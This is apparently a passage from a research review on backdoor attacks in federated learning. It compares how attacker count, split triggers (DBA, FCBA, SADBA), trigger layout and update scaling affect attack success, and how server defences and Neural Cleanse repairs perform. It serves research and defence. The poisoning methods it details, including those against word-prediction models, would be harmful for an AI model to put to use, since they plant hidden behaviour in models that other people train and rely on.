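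Wang and colleagues' attack refits its trigger to the shared model as training proceeds. The server picked ten of 200 clients at random each round, so the expected share of rounds with at least one attacker, from the hypergeometric formula, is 66% when 10% of clients are compromised, 81% at 15% and 95% at 25%. The attack already worked well at 10%, and at 15% and 25% its success rate quickly came close to 100%. Clean accuracy stayed stable throughout. These runs therefore mostly cover the range where attack success has already levelled off. The single-client experiments showed that fitted triggers can succeed partly without poisoning, which also leaves less room for extra attackers to make a difference.

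The word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues produced a different kind of curve. One successful model replacement is enough to plant the backdoor, so success depends mainly on whether the server selects any attacker at all. With eight compromised clients among 83,293 and 100 selected per round, an attacker appears about once in 100 rounds on average, and the chance of at least one appearing in that time is 62%. An average backdoor accuracy of 50% may therefore largely reflect the share of runs that contain an attack. With 40 compromised clients the chance would be 99%, and further clients would help only by renewing the backdoor. The 400 data-poisoning clients send about 48 updates over 100 rounds, each with a weight of 1/100, so their success has to build up gradually.

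### Results that do not fit the curve

Three studies report something other than a steady rise, and in two of them the design explains much of the difference.

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied personalised federated learning in which clients share the part of the network that extracts features but keep their own final classifiers. It tested one to five attackers among 50 clients, with five clients taking part in each round. Whenever there were two or more attackers, the experimenters put exactly two of them in every round. The results for two to five attackers therefore compare different numbers of malicious clients sending the same number of malicious updates.

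An attack that scales its updates by 5 had an attack success rate of 37% on MNIST with two attackers and 57% with five. On CIFAR-10, the rate rose from roughly 23% to 48%. The malicious share of each round did not change, so the gain must come from having more distinct clients. This is probably because the attackers' data differ, and a backdoor trained on more kinds of data has a better chance of working with the honest clients' many different classifiers. It is unclear whether the same holds when all clients share one model.

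The success of the paper's own attack depended much less on the number of attackers. The attack trains the shared feature extractor on the poisoned images and adds random noise to the attacker's classifier to imitate other clients' classifiers. Its success rate was 90% on MNIST and 54% on CIFAR-10 with one attacker, and 94% and 59% with two. On all three datasets, one client using this attack had a higher success rate than five using the scaling attack.

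Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Let's Focus* that their attack's success does not depend on the share of attackers. They study federated transfer learning, in which the server trains the feature extractor on public data and freezes it, and the clients train only the final layers. With ten clients, raising the attackers' share from 10% to 50% barely changed the ASR on three of four datasets. On the fourth, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, the ASR rose from around 60% to almost 100%. A single attacker was nearly as successful among 100 clients as among ten, with a difference of at most 5 points.

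The success rate above 60% probably comes from the trigger, since an update with a weight of 1/100 can hardly be responsible for it. Arazzi and colleagues use the frozen feature extractor to build a patch that carries the features of the target class, and they place it over the part of the image that matters most to the model. A clean classifier might well assign such an image to the target class. The ASR with zero attackers is missing, so a flat curve may mean that the attack needs few malicious clients or that it needs none. Ordinary fixed triggers, which have little effect on the frozen extractor, reached an ASR of only 4% to 19% with three attackers in ten clients.

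The third exception involves too many attackers rather than too few. Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022), in *Navigation as Attackers Wish?*, trained agents to move through photographed buildings by following spoken-style instructions, such as to walk along a corridor to the kitchen. Each of 61 buildings was a client, and the server selected 12 per round. The attack taught the agent to walk towards a visual pattern. Among the steps where the pattern is in view, ASR here is the share on which the agent heads for it.

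With five compromised buildings, about one per round, the attack success rate (ASR) in familiar buildings was 71% for one agent design and 87% for another, compared with 7% to 8% without an attack. Ordinary navigation was unaffected. More attackers made the ASR rise faster in both designs and reach a higher final value in one. But with 20 or more compromised buildings, about four per round, ordinary navigation became noticeably worse or unstable. Zhang and colleagues do not count this as a successful backdoor, a limit that a plot of ASR alone would not show.

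### Does the backdoor last longer?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether a backdoor lasts longer after the attackers leave if there were more of them. In the language-model studies, the malicious or affected clients keep training until the end, so nobody measured the effect of honest training afterwards. Wang and colleagues report that the backdoor became more persistent as the share of compromised clients grew from 10% to 25%, but they describe no period in that experiment without attackers. A separate CIFAR-10 test removed the attackers after 400 rounds, and the backdoor survived more than 1,000 rounds of honest training despite a server defence, but that test did not vary the number of attackers.

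The fading model from the earlier sections suggests that more attackers should help up to a point. In that model, the backdoor's progress was 54%, 85% and 92% with one, five and ten compromised clients among 100. If the backdoor works while its progress stays above 40%, and honest training undoes 1% per round after the attackers leave, it would last about 30 rounds with one client, 75 with five and 83 with ten. All three attacks would look equally successful while they were running, so the difference would appear only after they stopped. Going from five clients to ten would add only about eight rounds.

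The best evidence comes from the random-selection experiment by Lian and colleagues. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers kept a much higher attack success rate (ASR) than one, but they had also sent four times as many updates. A lone attacker came close to matching four when it sent as many scaled updates, so the backdoor seems to last longer with more attackers mainly because they send more updates.

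### Count or share?

Most experiments fix the size of the federation, so the number of attackers and their share rise together and predict the ASR equally well. Separating them requires comparing experiments, and neither predicts the ASR consistently from one experiment to another. The table shows five results with unscaled or barely scaled updates. The cumulative weight Ω is the sum of the malicious clients' shares of the average over all rounds, without the scaling factor.

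| Experiment | Malicious share | Updates, U | Weight, Ω | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one affected client | 10% | 100 | 10 | under 1% |
| Chen and colleagues, one attacker, average | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Lin and colleagues, one per round, MNIST | 10% | 10 | 1 | 0% |
| Lin and colleagues, one per round, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 69% |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 400 clients | 0.5% | 48 | 0.5 | 50% |

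(Chen and colleagues give the number of rounds as 10 in one place and 20 in another. The table uses 10.)

The same 10% share gave attack success rates from 0% to 69%, and the experiment with the greatest malicious weight had almost the lowest rate. Some of this variation comes from how intensively the clients trained on the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues' affected clients were honest, had only a tenth of their data poisoned and trained at a low learning rate, whereas the word-prediction attackers trained only on sequences ending in their chosen phrase. Some also comes from the backdoor itself, since it is easier to teach a model to finish one rare phrase with a fixed word than to recognise a trigger in any input.

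For a given task and poisoning method, the selection formulas suggest that attack success depends more on the attackers' share of clients than on their number, although with model replacement the number of clients selected per round and the length of training also matter. Among the experiments covered here, only that of Arazzi and colleagues varied the total number of clients, N, while keeping one attacker, and their trigger may have worked without any attacker.

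Longer training can also make up for a small share of attackers. CollaPois, whose attackers all push towards the same target model, had some success when 0.1% to 1% of clients were malicious, but it needed many rounds because there were so few malicious updates in each. A threshold such as "three clients in ten" therefore holds only for the attack, model and number of rounds used to measure it.

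## Does splitting the trigger help, or is it the extra attackers?

Most of the experiments so far gave every compromised client a complete trigger. The best-known multi-client attack instead cuts one trigger into pieces and gives each client one piece. The attacker combines the pieces only when using the finished model. Many papers credit the split with making backdoors stronger and more persistent. But a split trigger also requires several clients, so the gain could come from the extra clients alone.

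### One trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack. In its image experiments, the four-bar trigger described earlier is split among four compromised clients. Each draws one bar on some of its training images and gives those images the attacker's label, such as "bird" on CIFAR-10. No client trains on an image with all four bars. At test time the attacker draws all four, and the shared model outputs the target label.

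The attack also works on tables of numbers. Xie and colleagues divided 1.8 million loan records among 51 clients by US state. Three compromised clients each set two of the 91 columns to values slightly above their normal maximum.

For comparison, a single client trained on the complete trigger. The image experiments had 100 clients, with ten selected per round, and used two attack schedules. In one, the attackers joined every round. In the other, each attacker sent one update, multiplied by 100 so that it could fully replace the model. On MNIST, the four clients sent their updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single client sent its update in round 18, so both attacks finished in the same round.

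When the attackers joined every round, the split attack had the higher ASR on all four datasets. With single updates, both attacks worked at first, but the split attack lasted longer. On MNIST its ASR was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the lone client's attack. The complete trigger also outlasted each of its pieces, even though no client had trained on it.

Xie and colleagues looked at which parts of an image drove the model's decision. In one example, adding any single bar of the trigger to a handwritten 4 didn't change the answer, but adding all four bars made the model classify the image as a 2. This suggested that the model had learned a combined pattern that none of the clients held.

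The timing of the updates also mattered. When all four clients sent their scaled updates in the same round, the attack performed poorly and accuracy on the main task collapsed, because each client had used the full scaling factor, which causes the overshoot described earlier. Very long gaps between updates also hurt the attack on MNIST and the loan data, because the effect of the first updates faded before the last one arrived. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, gaps of one to 50 rounds made little difference.

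### Successors with more clients and overlapping pieces

*Beyond Traditional Threats* describes the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), which gives each malicious client a different subset of the trigger's pieces. It uses every subset except the empty set and the complete trigger. A trigger with g pieces has 2^g − 2 such subsets, so four pieces need 14 clients. After 120 rounds of honest training, FCBA's ASR was 99.5% on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on GTSRB, compared with 64.6%, 70.7% and 1.0% for DBA with four clients.

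The number of clients needed grows exponentially with the number of pieces, reaching 510 for nine pieces. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by spreading the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker has. It also chooses the trigger's position separately for each image, picks the images that contribute most to the backdoor, and adjusts the training of clients that lag behind. With four pieces and 50 honest rounds on Fashion-MNIST, its ASR was 49%, against 31% for FCBA.

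Feng and colleagues report that in a federation of 100 clients, SADBA needs at least 1% of them to be malicious, DBA 4% and FCBA 14%. These minimums are the number of clients each design needs to distribute its trigger pieces, not the number needed to reach a given attack success rate (ASR). SADBA's minimum therefore means only that the attack can run with one client. Its ASR gains are also hard to attribute to any one change, because SADBA alters several parts of the attack at once.

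If the server never selects the client that holds one piece of the trigger, the model is never trained on that piece. Lian and colleagues describe an attack called SSRDBA, modelled on secret sharing in cryptography, in which the clients' pieces overlap so that a subset of them is enough to cover the trigger.

Giving each piece of the trigger to two clients makes it less likely that a piece goes missing. Suppose the server selects ten of 100 clients per round and the attack lasts 20 rounds. If four clients hold one piece each, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them is never selected. If each client instead holds two neighbouring pieces, every piece has two holders, and the chance that some piece goes missing falls to about 5%. Over 200 rounds, the risk is negligible either way.

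### A weaker attack under random selection

Dao and colleagues found that splitting the trigger weakened the attack. In their benchmark's random-selection setting, they gave the assembled trigger as many pixels as the fixed trigger. On CIFAR-10, the split attack reached an ASR of 37.8%, against 58.2% for the fixed trigger. The split attack's ASR never passed 50%, so its lifespan was zero rounds. On FEMNIST, the split attack reached 0.2%, against 65.2% for the fixed trigger.

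Dao and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) to random client selection. Xie and colleagues had put the attackers into the same rounds, but random selection scatters them, so the updates for different pieces of the trigger no longer reinforce one another. When Dao and colleagues had the attackers participate together again, DBA's attack success rate and durability improved.

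Unlike the original comparison, this benchmark gives both attacks the same number of attackers. The attacks still differ in how much of the trigger each poisoned image contains, because the split attack puts only a fraction of the trigger's pixels in each one.

### Four attackers against one

Xie and colleagues tried to make their comparison fair by matching the total number of trigger pixels. Each of the four clients poisoned about as many images as the single client, but put only a quarter of the trigger pixels on each image. The totals differed by at most 4% on every dataset.

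The rest of the attacker budget was larger for the split attack, which had four times as many clients, malicious updates and poisoned images as the lone attacker, and four times the weight in the server's averages. In the MNIST run with single updates, the split attackers replaced the shared model four times and the lone attacker replaced it once.

The appendix to *DBA* includes a partial control in which the lone client attacks four times, with a quarter of the poisoned images in each update to keep the total constant. In one version, the client put fewer triggered images in each batch. The split attack did better on MNIST and the loan data, and the lone client did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. In the other version, the client trained on a quarter of its dataset each time, and the split attack lasted longer on all three image datasets. Xie and colleagues did not regard the first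 version as entirely fair, because the lone client attacked four times while each of the four split attackers attacked once, but testing whether splitting helps requires equal numbers of updates.

Later work did not settle the question. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of multi-client backdoors and found none that varied the number of attackers and the split independently. FCBA and DBA, for instance, used the same number of trigger pixels, but FCBA had 14 attackers and DBA had four. A study on graph data came closest, but it compared one client that trained on the complete trigger with two or three attackers that split it. It found that single pieces could work as well as the complete trigger, even after the lone client had trained on the complete one.

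Defence research, where DBA is a standard test, has the same problem. Among fifteen papers that test defences against DBA, Lian and colleagues found one that deliberately ran a complete-trigger attack with the same number of attackers. Three others had such a run somewhere in their setup, but none of the four presented it as a comparison with DBA.

### The missing comparison

Lian and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves, in 875 training runs. The main experiment used the same setup as their earlier comparison between random and forced participation, with unscaled updates and 100 honest rounds at the end. The clients' data were non-IID (Dirichlet alpha of 0.5), and the attack started from a model that had already trained without attackers.

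Each of the five random seeds fixed the division of the data, which clients were compromised and the server's selections, so the versions of the attack, called arms, differed only in what the attackers did. The table shows the main arms, with budgets relative to arm B.

| Arm | Attackers | Trigger on each poisoned image | Malicious updates | Poisoned images | Trigger pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
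| A | 1 | Complete | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 4 | Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | One piece each | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| D | 4 | Two overlapping pieces each | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B, quarter poison | 4 | Complete | 1 | 1/4 | about 1/4 |

The difference between B and A is the resource effect, the gain from adding attackers with the same trigger. The difference between C and B is the composition effect, the gain or loss from splitting the trigger among the same attackers. A split trigger puts fewer pixels on each image, so no single comparison can match both the number of images and the number of pixels. The arm with a quarter of the poison allows a comparison at equal pixel counts.

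This table gives the average ASR in percent under random selection.

| Dataset and network | End of attack: A | B | C | 100 rounds later: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5 | 92.0 | 36.0 | 18.4 | 67.3 | 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 96.1 | 98.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9 | 94.4 | 40.6 | 19.0 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
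| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 17.2 | 53.2 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 | 81.1 | 75.4 | 23.7 | 60.8 | 44.3 |

#### The gain from more attackers

Four attackers with the complete trigger did better than one in every seed of every setting. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 points across datasets, networks, schedules and times of measurement. The smallest gains came from MNIST with the fully connected network, where one attacker already did well. In a test that compared 14 attackers with one, the gain reached 83.4 points.

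The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Lian and colleagues tuned the number of passes a compromised client makes over its data (two, four or six) on arm B, and did not tune arm A separately. They chose two passes for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A lone attacker might have done much better with six, so the gains of 50 and 65 points on the small convolutional networks are probably too large. The gain of about 35 points on CIFAR-10 is easier to trust because the clients there already made six passes, the most tested.

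These gains are for a fixed patch. Extra clients add less when the trigger is fitted to the model, as the single-client experiments showed. Lian and colleagues tested a lone attacker with Neurotoxin, which did 8.3 points worse than the ordinary lone attacker on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at the end of the attack. They warn, however, that their version of Neurotoxin may be weaker than the tuned original.

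#### The effect of the split

With DBA's usual trigger, splitting did not consistently help. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split and complete triggers did equally well at the end of the attack. The split backdoor then faded faster and was 9.6 points behind after 100 honest rounds. With VGG-11 it was 16.5 points behind. On the fully connected networks the split trigger was slightly ahead, but most of those runs were already close to 100%.

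The small convolutional networks show how easily tuning can produce a false result. On MNIST, the split trigger trailed the complete trigger by 56 points. The standard deviation across seeds was 49 points because the split trigger worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. Two passes over the data were enough to learn a complete trigger but often too few to learn a single small bar.

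When Lian and colleagues used the best setting for each arm, which was six passes for both, the split trigger matched or slightly beat the complete one. After 100 honest rounds on MNIST, the split trigger was ahead by 8.7 points, though individual seeds ranged from 22 points behind to 21 ahead. Wherever both arms had the same tuning budget, including tests with other trigger layouts, the composition effect ranged from −16.5 to +18.5 points.

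Dao and colleagues' FEMNIST model is also a small convolutional network, so the 0.2% may come partly from trigger pieces that are too faint to learn. When Lian and colleagues put the attackers into the same rounds, the split trigger's deficit at the end of the attack shrank from 54 to 21 points with the Fashion-MNIST convolutional network, but the gap changed little on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Random selection alone does not explain the 20-point deficit that Dao and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, since Lian and colleagues found almost no deficit with ResNet-18 under the same kind of selection.

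#### FCBA and overlapping pieces

Lian and colleagues also tested the successors' ideas with the number of attackers held constant. Fourteen clients with FCBA's combinations beat fourteen clients with the complete trigger in every seed. After 100 honest rounds, the margin was 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST. Going from one attacker to fourteen with the complete trigger added 58.2 and 83.4 points in the same settings. FCBA's combinations therefore help, but most of an attacker's gain comes from having 14 clients.

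On CIFAR-10 under random selection, clients with two overlapping pieces each kept an ASR 13 to 14 points higher after 100 honest rounds than clients with one piece each. Their ASR was about the same as the complete trigger's, with half of its pixels. Since 200 rounds is long enough for every client to take part, the gain probably comes from stronger training on each piece, and very little of it from overlap making up for absent clients.

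### More updates or more identities?

An extra attacker adds both a new client and that client's updates. Lian and colleagues separated the two on CIFAR-10 with a scaled-update test modelled on DBA's single-update schedule. A lone client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four clients. The difference ranged from −2.8 to +12.1 points across seeds, so the lone client did better in some of them.

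The same experiment reproduces and explains the original DBA result. After 100 honest rounds, four clients with one piece of the trigger each kept 8.5 points more ASR than a lone client that attacked once, as Xie and colleagues would predict. But when the four clients used the complete trigger, their lead over the lone client was 22.8 points. The split attack did worse than the complete-trigger attack by the same four clients in every seed, by 12.8 points on average. These averages imply that a lone client that attacked four times also finished about 7 points ahead of the four clients with pieces.

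This suggests that the number of updates matters. The lone client that attacked four times matched the four clients with the complete trigger in updates, rounds and scaling, but used one identity instead of four. Each of the four clients also had its own data, which may explain part of the remaining 6.1 points.

The control experiments in *Beyond Traditional Threats* give limited support to the same conclusion. They held the total number of trigger pixels constant and varied how the attackers delivered them. When four clients, each with one piece of the trigger, spread their attack over 14 rounds, the backdoor was more persistent than with the usual four rounds. Using 14 different clients for the same 14 rounds had no consistent effect across the three datasets.

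Another comparison by Lian and colleagues suggests that the number of malicious updates matters more than the number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, cutting each of the four clients' poisoned images to a quarter lowered the ASR at the end of the attack by 6.4 points. Removing three of the four clients, which cuts the poisoned images by the same factor but also removes three quarters of the malicious updates, lowered it by 35.5 points. With the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the drops were 23.6 and 64.6 points, so the number of poisoned images mattered more there. These results fit the earlier explanation that extra poisoned images cannot raise a client's fixed weight in the average.

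Adding attacker identities still helps when clients are selected at random, because the server then picks the attacker's clients more often. It may also help in personalised learning, where Ye and colleagues found that using distinct attackers strengthened the attack even when the number of updates was the same.

The evidence for equal updates covers only scaled updates on one dataset and one network. Lian and colleagues added this test after they knew the main results and present it as exploratory. They matched DBA's effective scaling but kept their own, lower learning rates. For unscaled updates, a fair test would compare one client attacking in 80 rounds with four clients attacking together in 20. Lian and colleagues did not run this comparison.

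### The position of the pieces

The compact layout that DBA uses is a poor one for the attacker. Lian and colleagues moved the same four bars to the four corners of the image and repeated the comparison. The table gives the split trigger's lead over the complete trigger in points, with four attackers and random selection in both cases.

| Dataset and network | Compact: end of attack | Compact: 100 rounds later | Corners: end of attack | Corners: 100 rounds later |
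|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 | −9.6 | +7.1 | +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 | −16.5 | +5.8 | +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | −7.0 | +6.8 | +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.2 | −1.3 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

With the corner layout, the split trigger beat the complete trigger in every seed of all four settings. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, moving the pieces raised the split trigger's ASR after 100 honest rounds by 28.5 points but changed the complete trigger's by only 2.3 points. With equal numbers of trigger pixels, the split trigger led by 29.0 points. In an intermediate layout, with the bars eight pixels apart, it led by 3.8 points.

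Xie and colleagues had reported the opposite. They also varied the distance between the pieces, and both the immediate and the later ASR were low on all three image datasets when the pieces were in the four corners. They suggested that convolutional networks could not recognise a trigger whose parts were so far apart, because these networks process small neighbourhoods of pixels first.

Differences between the experiments may explain some of this conflict. Xie and colleagues varied the layout with single scaled updates, while Lian and colleagues tested only the corners, with unscaled updates over 200 rounds. Each scaled update replaces the model with the client's own, so a client that trains only on a bar in one corner may partly erase what the model learned about the bars in the others. When clients participate at random with unscaled updates, all four pieces keep reappearing in training.

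The network matters as well. On small convolutional networks, Lian and colleagues' corner split trailed the complete trigger by about 63 points at the end of the attack, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' result on MNIST. However, the clients made only two passes over their data, a setting that had already put the compact split at a disadvantage, and Lian and colleagues did not repeat the test with more passes.

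The corner result was another late addition to the study. Five seeds with the same sign give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625 for any single comparison, so the consistency across settings is more convincing than any one of them. The cause of the gain is also unclear, because moving the bars to the corners changes both their distance from one another and their position in the image, and the corners of a photo rarely contain the main object. Xie and colleagues had already found that a trigger over the middle of an MNIST digit is harder to plant and fades sooner.

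### Four small backdoors instead of one

If a split attack teaches the model a composite pattern, a single piece should have little effect on its own. Lian and colleagues tested this by measuring the ASR of all 15 combinations of the four pieces. The best single piece's median ASR was 86% of the complete trigger's in models trained on pieces, and 19% in models trained on the complete trigger.

One piece of the trigger alone reached an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 models from split attacks and in none of the 60 models trained on the complete trigger. Adding the other three pieces to the best one raised the ASR by a median of 13 points in models from split attacks and 76 points in models trained on the complete trigger. Lian and colleagues found no model in any arm that needed the whole trigger, meaning an ASR of at least 80% with all four pieces and at most 20% with any fewer.

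Xie and colleagues' example of the handwritten 4, where no single bar changed the model's answer, is therefore not typical of Lian and colleagues' models. In both studies the complete trigger works better than any one piece, but the results differ on how much a piece can do alone. A split attack seems to plant several partly working backdoors with the same target label, which a test image with all four bars activates together. Similarly, in the earlier experiments, clients with distinct triggers could share a target class without interfering with each other.

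Researchers also need to measure the ASR of single trigger pieces, which none of the fifteen papers that use DBA as a standard test reports. If a defence lowers the ASR of the complete trigger to 10%, a single piece could in principle still work without the published number showing it.

All of these measurements used visible patches as triggers in image classifiers trained with FedAvg. Text triggers work differently, because a language model can learn an order or combination of tokens, and text has no equivalent of moving a bar to the corner of an image. Lian and colleagues list three kinds of trigger as untested: split text triggers, triggers that need no change to the input, and triggers that the attacker optimises during training.

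### Repairing a model after the attack

A server could also try to remove a backdoor after training. Lian and colleagues tested three repairs on CIFAR-10 models, assuming the server has 100 clean images. Fine-tuning trains the model further on those images. Fine-pruning removes network channels that respond weakly to clean images before fine-tuning. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the target label, then retrains the model on images that carry this pattern and their correct labels.

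Fine-tuning and fine-pruning hardly changed the ASR but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR more, though it lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after Neural Cleanse, with four attackers in every row.

| Network and layout | Training trigger | Before | After | Best single piece after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
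| ResNet-18, compact | Complete | 87.0 | 20.9 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18, compact | Split | 86.4 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| VGG-11, compact | Complete | 81.1 | 27.7 | 5.0 |
| VGG-11, compact | Split | 75.4 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-18, corners | Complete | 85.7 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-18, corners | Split | 92.7 | 58.4 | 11.2 |

None of the repaired models showed the feared outcome of a disabled complete trigger and a working piece, which Lian and colleagues defined as an ASR below 20% for the complete trigger and at least 50% for one piece. On VGG-11, the best piece was slightly more effective than the complete trigger on average after the repair, but neither worked well.

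The layout mattered again. In the corner layout, the split backdoor's lead over the complete one grew from 7.1 to 23.0 points after the repair, and the final lead was at least 13 points in every seed. By then, even the best single piece had an ASR of only 11.2%, but the four together still fooled the model more than half the time. Neural Cleanse looks for one small pattern, which may make the remains of four separate backdoors harder to remove. Lian and colleagues do not determine the cause, and they tried each repair with only one configuration and one set of 100 clean images.

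## How do server defences change the number of attackers needed?

Neural Cleanse and the other repairs work on a finished model, but most defences act earlier, when the server combines the updates of a round. These defences change how much each extra attacker strengthens the attack. A limit on update length makes the attack's strength proportional to the number of attackers, whereas a rule that discards outliers withstands attackers up to some number per round and can fail beyond it. Some defences work better against larger groups, because colluding clients tend to send similar updates. Few experiments vary the number of attackers while a defence is running, so part of the answer has to come from arithmetic and comparisons between studies.

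### Limiting the length of updates

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a bound C to length C. As worked out earlier, m attackers among n equally weighted clients can then move the model by at most ηmC/n per round, so moving it further in one round requires more attackers.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping in 2019 on their handwriting task, with 30 writers per round, a server rate of 1 and one attacker in every round. They assumed the attacker knows the bound and trains an update that just fits within it. The table shows how far attackers could move the model per round under the three bounds. Only the one-attacker column corresponds to an experiment.

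| Bound C | One attacker | Two attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2, so even the tightest bound left nearly all of them unchanged. A bound of 3 stopped the attack and hardly changed accuracy on the main task, but the backdoor still worked with a bound of 5. The combined push needed for this task was therefore between 0.10 and 0.17 per round, which two attackers could supply even under the bound of 3. One attacker per round corresponds to about 112 compromised writers out of 3,383, so the bound of 3 would raise the number needed to between 112 and about 190, assuming that only the length of the combined push matters.

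The server cannot tighten the clipping bound indefinitely, because a bound well below 2 would also shorten many honest updates and slow training. Clipping can reduce a malicious client's influence to roughly that of an ordinary client, but not much further.

Sun and colleagues also added a little random noise to every parameter. With a bound of 5, which did not stop the attack alone, the noise weakened the backdoor without hurting the main task much. The amount of noise does not depend on the number of attackers, but their combined influence on the model grows with m, so a larger group would presumably need more noise. More noise can also damage the model's normal performance. In the language-model experiments of Chen and colleagues, noise strong enough for a formal privacy guarantee reduced the ASR to 0% for all five triggers, but the model then produced gibberish. A milder version, which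 adapts the noise to the size of the updates, left the ASR between 47% and 87%.

Clipping looked more promising in 2019 than it does now. It works well against attackers who rely on scaling their updates, but much less well against attackers who don't scale them or against the planning attack of Wen and colleagues.

### Rules that tolerate a limited number of attackers

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot control. For example, the trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter before averaging the rest. Most such rules need a number f, the maximum number of malicious updates they should tolerate in a round, and f must be below n/2. If m exceeds f, the attackers may be able to control the result.

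The number of clients per round largely cancels out under plain averaging, but it matters under a rule with a threshold. Such a rule is sensitive to the worst round as well as the average one, and the share of attackers varies more between small rounds.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* gives a condition under which m stays within f in all T rounds, except with a probability of at most ε:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(T/\varepsilon)}{D(f/n,\; M/N)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

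The function D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the tolerated share f/n lies above the true share M/N. A server that selects all N clients meets the requirement automatically if f is at least M. Since f has to stay below n/2, a suitable f is guaranteed to exist once n reaches

$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D(1/2,\; M/N)} \right\rceil + 2$$

For 500 rounds and 99% confidence, the numerator is ln(200,000), or about 12.2. If 10% of clients are malicious, the denominator is 0.51. The quotient rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26. The table gives the results for other shares of malicious clients.

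| Malicious share, M/N | Clients needed per round | Average attackers in such a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 26 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 57 | 11.4 |
| 30% | 143 | 42.9 |

The number of clients required per round depends on the attackers' share of clients, so it is the same for a federation of a thousand clients as for one of ten million. It grows slowly with the length of training. At a 10% share, training for 10,000 rounds requires 32 clients per round, compared with 26 for a shorter run.

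Most of the simulations discussed so far select ten clients per round, and this guarantee covers rounds of that size only if at most about 1% of clients are malicious. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten at random, the probability that at least half of a round is malicious is only 0.07%, but the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is about 29%. The formula can also require more clients than necessary. With four attackers among 100 clients, it requires 16 clients per round, although ten are enough because four attackers can never make up half of a round of ten.

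The experiments in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* show the same gap between the guarantee and what training needs. With 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, training on handwriting failed when the server selected fewer than 30 clients per round, whereas the formula requires 57. In another experiment, with 15 malicious clients, the server selected 26 per round and tolerated 11 bad updates, although the average round contained only 2.6. Tolerating more bad updates increases the error that remains after long training, which grows with f/n and with the differences between honest clients' data.

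These results concern attackers who want to disrupt training, for instance by reversing the direction of their updates. The theorem guarantees that the model gets close to a point where the honest clients' average loss is nearly flat. Honest clients hold no triggered examples, so a model with a backdoor could satisfy that guarantee. A single round with too many attackers also doesn't necessarily plant a backdoor, unless they scale up their updates. The sample sizes therefore indicate when a rule can work as designed, not how many attackers a backdoor needs.

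### Four attackers against four defences

Lian and colleagues tested backdoors directly, using the random-selection setup of their main experiment with four attackers among 100 clients. The runs covered four defences:

- Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to the others and drops the rest. Here it allowed for two malicious updates per round.
- FLAME groups updates by direction and discards outliers, then clips the remaining updates to the median length and adds noise.
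- FLTrust computes a reference update on 100 clean images that the server holds, and gives more weight to clients whose updates agree with it.
- The fourth defence combines clipping with noise.

The table shows the ASR in percent at the end of the attack for attackers using the complete trigger. The last column gives the share of malicious updates that the server let into the average.

| Defence | MNIST, convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Malicious updates accepted on CIFAR-10 |
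|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 94.4 | 87.0 | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.2 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 5% |
| FLAME | 0.1 | 1.7 | 27.7 | 22% |
| FLTrust | 0.2 | 2.7 | 20.6 | 64% |
| Clipping and noise | 0.4 | 66.2 | 71.5 | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, four attackers facing Multi-Krum, FLAME or FLTrust did worse than the 51.5% that a lone attacker reached with no defence. Multi-Krum accepted about four of their roughly 80 updates and FLAME about 17, slightly fewer than the 20 that a lone attacker would send. FLTrust accepted far more, but it can give an accepted update very little weight. FLAME had the lowest clean accuracy of the four defences, at 81.5%, about five points below clipping or FLTrust.

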